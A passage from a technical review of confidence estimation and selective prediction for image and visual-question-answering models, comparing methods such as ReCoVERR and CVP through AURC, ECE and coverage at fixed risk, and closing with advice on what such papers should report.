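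Despite this finding, the confidence still helps a user decide which answers to trust, with an AUROC of 0.764. Confidence can be calibrated without being based on the written reasoning, and the model may judge the difficulty of the question directly. Its confidence also depends on the picture. When Xiao and colleagues removed the images from one mathematics benchmark, the trained model's average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.22. But high confidence is poor evidence that the accompanying explanation is sound.

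### Gathering evidence before declining

Srinivasan and colleagues' method, ReCoVERR, tries to answer more questions without exceeding a risk limit. When confidence is too low, it looks for supporting evidence before declining:

1. An object detector and a captioning model describe the picture.
2. A language model writes up to ten related questions, and the vision-language model answers them.
3. The method keeps answers that are confident enough and that affect whether the original answer is likely to be true.
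4. If the evidence supports the original answer with a probability of at least 0.9, the system gives that answer. Otherwise it repeats steps 2 to 4, up to ten times, and then declines.

The system never changes its original answer, so any gain in coverage comes from better selection or from accepting more risk. On 1,000 VQA 2.0 questions with a 10% risk limit, the results were as follows. The last column is calculated from the others:

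| Model | Coverage before | Coverage after | Risk before | Risk after | Error rate of added answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 15.5% | 29.7% | 7.7% | 11.8% | 16% |
| InstructBLIP | 41.1% | 45.8% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 62.3% | 67.9% | 10.4% | 11.8% | 27% |

BLIP2's coverage nearly doubled, but risk rose for all three models and ended above the limit. BLIP2's risk started well below 10%, so a lower confidence threshold would also have gained some coverage. Step 1 alone raised its coverage to 27.9%, and the follow-up questions added little.

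### Checking answers against a retrieved memory

*Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stored set of captioned pictures to decide which generated captions to trust. A softmax can't compare a caption with every other possible caption, so the method uses a separate model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for matching pairs. The simplest confidence score is the similarity between the picture's list and the caption's list.

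One method, which requires no training, retrieves captions of similar pictures and averages the vectors that represent them. This gives a more stable estimate of what a correct caption should look like. The method then compares the generated caption with this average and checks whether the caption fits better than altered versions with different nouns.

For captions that BLIP-2 wrote for COCO photographs, the memory lowered AURC, the average risk over all coverages, from 0.136 to 0.109. The captions were the same, so the improvement came entirely from ranking them better. But the memory has to suit the task. When the method classified pet breeds, AURC was 0.169 without a memory, 0.076 with one made of pet photographs and 0.228 with one made of flower photographs.

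The main experiments cover captioning, matching pictures to text, and classification. Short VQA answers would need an extra step, because an answer like "yes" doesn't describe a picture. One could first combine the question and answer into a statement, as ReCoVERR does.

### VQA 2.0 in 2026

Researchers still use VQA 2.0 to test models that write their answers, but it is no longer the main benchmark for the models' confidence. Ta, Xiao, Yang and their colleagues all use A-OKVQA and harder or more specialized tests instead. Wang and colleagues altered the pictures or questions in three data sets, including VQA 2.0, and checked whether uncertainty scores rose. Across the three, the scores rose by more than chance would explain in 117 of 168 settings with altered pictures, but in only 61 of 120 with altered questions.

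On 2,000 VQA 2.0 validation questions, Erol found that a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average token probability of 0.999 but an accuracy of 55.6%, which gives an ECE of 0.443. Every answer fell into the top confidence bin, so the ECE adds almost no information beyond the accuracy. Erol suggests that the high probabilities may be partly due to short answers, since an answer of one or two tokens can easily have a probability near 1.

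Erol also concludes that no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones. The ECE result doesn't prove this, because confidences of 0.9990 and 0.9999 share a bin but a threshold could still fall between them. An AUROC or a risk-coverage curve would settle the question. Neither Erol nor Wang and colleagues report C@1% on VQA 2.0, so their results can't be compared with the coverages for BEiT-3.

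Short answers also help because they leave fewer possible wordings and reduce the effect of answer length. When Wang and colleagues told four models to answer briefly, refusal rates on poor photographs fell from 27–71% to 11–43%.

InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 were trained on VQA 2.0, but BLIP2 was not. This may be one reason the first two could answer so many more questions at similar risk, though the models differ in other ways too. Training on the official training questions is legitimate, but it means the results reflect performance on familiar kinds of question. If a model had also seen the validation questions, its measured accuracy and coverage could be far too high, and a threshold chosen on questions it had memorized would let through too many errors in use.

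## Comparing methods that also change accuracy

Papers on uncertainty often conclude that method X estimates uncertainty better than method Y because X scores better on an uncertainty measure. This follows only if X and Y are equally accurate or the measure doesn't respond to accuracy. Their logits must also be equally well scaled, because otherwise a single fitted temperature might close the gap. Finally, X must have had no more computing time than Y, and no more tuning toward the measure.

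A score that combines accuracy with how well a classifier ranks its answers makes the premise about accuracy hard to check. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods with an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Their score is the accuracy of the answers a classifier keeps, averaged over all rejection rates, which equals 1 minus AURC. The ordinary network scored 0.927, and only six methods beat it. The best was a deep ensemble, which scored 0.935 and so lowered AURC from 0.073 to 0.065. An ensemble with 11% fewer errors, spread through the ranking in the same way, would get the same score without ranking its answers any better. The results table has no accuracy column, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

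### Better answers on ImageNet

The June 2026 tests of Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP) by Wieczorek and colleagues include enough figures to separate the two explanations. All the methods use the same trained weights and differ only in how they make predictions. These are the averages for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with time relative to one sampled pass and AURC in percent. The last column is calculated from the others:

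| Method | Time | Accuracy | ECE | C@1% | AURC | AURC / error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network | 1.0 | 77.2% | 3.48% | 23.7% | 6.26 | 0.275 |
| Mean network, temperature scaling | 1.0 | 77.2% | 1.34% | 23.5% | 6.28 | 0.275 |
| Two samples | 2.0 | 76.4% | 1.18% | 22.2% | 6.69 | 0.283 |
| Four samples | 4.0 | 76.9% | 1.60% | 23.0% | 6.49 | 0.281 |
| CVP | 2.9 | 77.5% | 1.40% | 23.8% | 6.18 | 0.275 |

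On a large test set, an error that is a fraction q of the way down the ranking has a weight of about log(1/q) in AURC, which is 0.69 at the middle and 0.29 three-quarters of the way down. AURC is therefore the error rate multiplied by the average weight of an error. The last column gives this average weight.

Averaging two samples cuts ECE by two-thirds but makes accuracy, coverage and AURC worse. About half of the rise in AURC comes from the extra errors and half from errors ranking higher. Temperature scaling achieves nearly the same ECE without changing any answers.

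CVP lowers AURC by 0.08, but the average weight of an error stays at 0.275. Its error rate is 0.3 points lower, and 0.3 × 0.275 is 0.08, so the higher accuracy can account for the whole gain. CVP's ECE is no better than that of temperature scaling, and its coverage at 1% risk is within the margin of error of the mean network's. On ImageNet, CVP therefore gives slightly more accurate answers, but there is little evidence that its confidences are better.

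The average weight can rise even when ranking does not improve, because it rises when a model corrects only its least confident errors. If all the errors that CVP corrected had been at the very bottom of the ranking, this alone would have raised the average weight to 0.278. A small improvement in ranking is therefore still possible.

### Better ranking on VQA 2.0

The same calculation gives a different result for the two VQA models:

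| Network | Method | Time | Accuracy | ECE | C@1% | AURC | AURC / error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-3 base | Mean network | 1.0 | 73.8% | 3.83% | 22.1% | 7.67 | 0.293 |
| | Two samples | 2.0 | 73.3% | 2.53% | 21.8% | 7.94 | 0.297 |
| | Four samples | 4.0 | 73.5% | 2.15% | 22.7% | 7.76 | 0.293 |
| | CVP | 2.3 | 73.8% | 3.17% | 24.6% | 7.57 | 0.289 |
| ViLT | Mean network | 1.0 | 69.2% | 7.72% | 13.3% | 10.53 | 0.342 |
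| | Two samples | 2.0 | 68.0% | 2.90% | 13.2% | 11.43 | 0.357 |
| | Four samples | 4.0 | 68.6% | 2.06% | 15.7% | 10.87 | 0.346 |
| | CVP | 2.2 | 69.3% | 3.69% | 17.4% | 10.30 | 0.336 |

With BEiT-3, CVP raises C@1% by 2.5 points, several times the standard errors of 0.2 and 0.4, and leaves accuracy unchanged. With ViLT, it raises C@1% by 4.1 points and accuracy by only 0.1. Because accuracy barely changes, better ranking must explain most of both gains in C@1%.

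Using four samples also raises ViLT's coverage at 1% risk (C@1%) by 2.4 points. Accuracy falls by 0.6 points, so higher overall accuracy can't explain the gain. But AURC gets worse, because sampling improves the ranking only among the most confident answers. At 5% risk, coverage falls from 37.7% to 36.1%.

Choosing by ECE would give the wrong method here, since ECE is lowest with four samples for both networks. It would also favor the older rule for normalization layers over CVP's. When Wieczorek and colleagues replaced CVP's rule with the older one, average ECE over six benchmarks improved from 2.19% to 2.06%, but average C@1% fell from 28.7% to 26.0%.

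The size of CVP's advantage also depends on the baseline. The paper's abstract reports that, with ViLT, CVP reaches 10.8% coverage at 0.5% risk, compared with 2.6% for the earlier method Streamlining. Ordinary sampling with four samples reaches 10.5%, so CVP's main advantage over sampling is that it takes about half the time.

### Keeping the answers fixed

Yukun Ding and colleagues urge researchers to compare uncertainty estimates on the same set of answers. Training a selector on a frozen network allows this because the network's answers don't change.

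Researchers could also apply this control to methods that change answers. For example, they could keep the mean network's answers and rank them by the probability that CVP gives each one. They could then do the reverse, ranking CVP's answers by the mean network's probabilities. Suppose C@1% came out like this:

| | Old scores | New scores |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 20% | 24% |
| New answers | 21% | 27% |

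The new scores add four points with the old answers and six with the new ones, so they account for between four and six of the seven points. The exact share can't be calculated because the new answers and new scores add more together than the sum of what each adds alone.

Using the same answers for every method removes any effect of accuracy, but it also leaves out part of the purpose of averaging, which is to correct mistakes. It can also disadvantage a method whose scores suit only its own answers. Subtracting accuracy from a combined score, such as PAvPU, is a rougher way to remove the effect of accuracy.

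### A temperature for every method

Fitting a temperature for each method removes differences in overall confidence, as the calibrated log-likelihood does for NLL. Minderer and colleagues show why this matters using label smoothing, a training technique that moves a little of the target probability from the labeled class to the others. Networks trained with label smoothing had the lowest ECE on corrupted ImageNet images before any temperature was fitted, because they were less confident and these images are harder. After they fitted a temperature on clean images, the network trained without label smoothing had the lowest ECE at every strength of corruption.

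The CVP study applies this control only in part. Temperature scaling, Streamlining and CVP all used the same held-out data to adjust their confidences, but the sampled predictions were not adjusted. Fitting a temperature to them might have lowered their ECE on ImageNet, which was 1.60% with four samples.

Temperature scaling can also affect the ranking of images. In Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, it lowered the ImageNet score from 0.927 to 0.914, a bigger change than the ensemble's gain. Scaling can't change a network's answers, so either the ranking got worse or the two networks differed in some other way. Hofman and colleagues rank images by each method's total uncertainty instead of its highest probability, which may make the ranking more sensitive to temperature. In the CVP study, scaling barely changed AURC.

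### Matching architecture or accuracy

Galil and colleagues matched architecture and training in their distillation pairs, but the two networks in a pair could still differ in accuracy.

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) matched accuracy instead, comparing an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network on CIFAR-10. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 and improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images (correlation 0.81), so the ensemble provided little benefit that a larger network could not.

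For ImageNet, Abe and colleagues tested whether ensembles perform better than single networks on unfamiliar images. They plotted each model's score on the original test images against its score on newly collected photographs. Ensembles followed the same trend as 78 single networks for accuracy, NLL and the Brier score, so an ensemble did about as well on the new photographs as a typical single network with the same score on the original images.

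Abe and colleagues also use an identity that helps explain why ensembles get good Brier scores:

ensemble's Brier score = average Brier score of its members − variance of their predictions

Here the variance is the sum of each class's variance across the members. Suppose two networks give the true class, one of two, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The ensemble averages their probabilities to 0.7 and scores 0.18. The difference of 0.08 equals the variance and would be the same if the other class were true. Averaging therefore improves on the members' average score even if their disagreement doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

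Matching accuracy has drawbacks. Two models with the same accuracy can be right about different images. Matching also ignores the advantage of a method that reaches that accuracy more easily. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. On ImageNet, they tested ensembles of same-architecture networks for only three architectures.

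### Distance from the best possible selector

Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a model's accuracy at each coverage falls below that of a perfect ranking of the same answers. The average gap, called the excess AURC, is 3.44 for the mean ResNet-50, 3.43 for CVP and 3.66 for two samples. This agrees with the result from the average weights.

However, the gap also depends on whether the images contain enough information to predict which answers are wrong. Suppose every answer has a 75% chance of being right, and nothing in the images shows which ones are wrong. At 50% coverage, a perfect ranking would give 100% accuracy, and any real selector would give about 75%. No real selector could avoid this gap of about 25 points.

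Rabanser and Papernot therefore derive an upper bound on the gap, made up of label noise, the limits of the network, ranking error and chance variation, plus a term for imperfect training and unfamiliar data. They define ranking error as the accuracy lost by not choosing the answers most likely to be right, which is zero in the example. They concede that it is difficult to attribute the gap uniquely to these parts because they interact. A larger network, for instance, often improves both its answers and their ranking.

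A more practical check is to train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If it predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can still improve. CLIP-ViL's trained selector did this on VQA 2.0.

### Equal computing time and tuning

CVP uses three times the computing time, so it should be compared with other methods that take a similar amount. Its test time falls between those of the two-sample and four-sample baselines. It has better accuracy, AURC and C@1% than both on ImageNet and VQA 2.0, so the extra time alone doesn't explain its advantage over sampling. With BEiT-3 base, its C@1% of 24.6% is close to the 24.7% that 64 samples gave in the earlier VQA study, although that study used fewer training runs and a different selector.

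Methods with equal test time can still differ in the other resources they need, such as extra memory for CVP or extra training for an ensemble. The CVP study also doesn't test a larger conventional network that takes the same time, which Abe and colleagues' results suggest as an alternative.

Tuning can favor one method even when all the methods use the same weights. For every model except the ResNet-50, Wieczorek and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the lowest validation AURC with eight samples. Those settings may suit CVP, which approximates sampling, better than the mean network. Tuning the mean network separately would show how large this effect is, but the two methods would then no longer share weights.

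### Paired differences between runs

Wieczorek and colleagues used five training runs for each network on ImageNet and VQA 2.0, and report a standard error for each method. Because each run provides the weights for every method, they could also have calculated the difference within each run. Suppose the values of C@1% were as follows:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
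| Mean network | 20.0 | 21.0 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 22.0 |
| New method | 21.0 | 21.8 | 23.1 | 24.0 | 25.1 | 23.0 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Each method has a standard error of about 0.7, and the difference between them is 1.0. If we treat the methods as independent, the standard error of that difference is 1.0, so it could easily be due to chance. The paired differences have a standard error of only 0.05, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.85 to 1.15. Pairing could also show whether CVP's 0.1-point lead in C@1% on ImageNet is consistent.

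More runs also narrow the interval. With five runs, a 95% interval extends 2.8 standard errors on each side, compared with 4.3 for three runs.

Repeated runs don't measure how much results would vary with different test images, because every run uses the same images and the same wrong labels. Researchers can estimate this variation by repeatedly drawing new test sets at random from the existing one. On VQA 2.0, they should draw images and keep all the questions about each image together, since those questions are not independent.

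Small differences should also be read with caution when a paper gives two different figures for the same method. Averaged over the six benchmarks, CVP's C@1% is 29.2% in one table and 28.7% in another. Removing CVP's exact rule for activation functions lowered the 28.7% figure by 0.5 points, which is no more than the difference between the tables.

### When the combined score is the right one

Someone choosing a system pays for its errors and for the questions it declines, whatever their cause. The average cost per question is

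cost = (cost of an error × coverage × risk) + (cost of declining × share declined)

A method that lowers this cost is better for that user, even if the whole gain comes from accuracy. Comparing methods on the same answers or at matched accuracy would leave out that gain.

Minderer and colleagues used this kind of cost to compare the value of accuracy and calibration. In one pair of models, a ResNeXt had an error rate about three percentage points lower than a vision transformer's, but its ECE was about three points higher. The more accurate ResNeXt had the lower cost in most practical settings.

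However, calibration can have little effect on their results. They compare two networks that decline the same share of images, so the penalty for declining is equal and the network with the lower risk has the lower total penalty, however heavily errors are penalized. Only the ranking of the confidences affects the result, not their values.

The confidence values matter to a user who sets a threshold on them. Suppose the penalty is 1 for accepting a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining an answer, so the user accepts answers only when confidence is above 0.8. One network is right 75% of the time and always assigns a confidence of 0.75, so the user declines all its answers, for a penalty of 0.20 each. Another is right 78% of the time but always assigns 0.90, so the user accepts all its answers, for an average penalty of 0.22. The less accurate network therefore results in a lower penalty. Correcting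 the other network's confidence to 0.78 removes this difference, because the user then declines its answers too.

Effective Reliability applies the same reasoning. CVP changed the mean network's scores, in percent, as follows:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | ResNet-50, ImageNet | BEiT-3 base, VQA 2.0 | ViLT, VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.4 → 31.8 | 34.6 → 34.9 | 24.7 → 25.6 |
| 50 | 11.2 → 10.7 | 16.9 → 18.2 | 9.1 → 12.3 |
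| 100 | 3.3 → 4.0 | 11.2 → 11.7 | 5.4 → 8.3 |

ViLT users benefit at every penalty. On ImageNet, the changes are small, and some improve results while others worsen them, so they are a weak reason to accept nearly three times the computing time.

The combined score is less useful to a researcher who wants to add the method to a different network. The gain may disappear on a stronger network if it came from correcting errors that network doesn't make. A better ranking might carry over, but only a test on the new network can confirm that.

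### What to report

A paper that compares such methods should do the following:

1. State whether the claim is that the whole system is better or that its confidences are better for the same answers. A combined score supports only the first claim.
2. Give accuracy beside every uncertainty score, along with how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in overall accuracy.
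3. Fit a temperature for every method on the same held-out data, and give ECE and NLL before and after. The results before scaling matter to users who have no labels.
4. Rank the baseline's answers by the new method's scores. This shows whether the scores help when the answers stay the same.
5. Give coverage at a stated risk and Effective Reliability at a stated penalty, with thresholds chosen on validation data. Users can then pick the figures closest to their own costs.
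6. List the test time, memory, training runs and tuning goal for each method, and include a baseline with the same test time.
7. Use at least five training runs, and give an interval for the paired difference wherever methods share trained weights. For methods with separate training, compare their results on the same resampled photographs.
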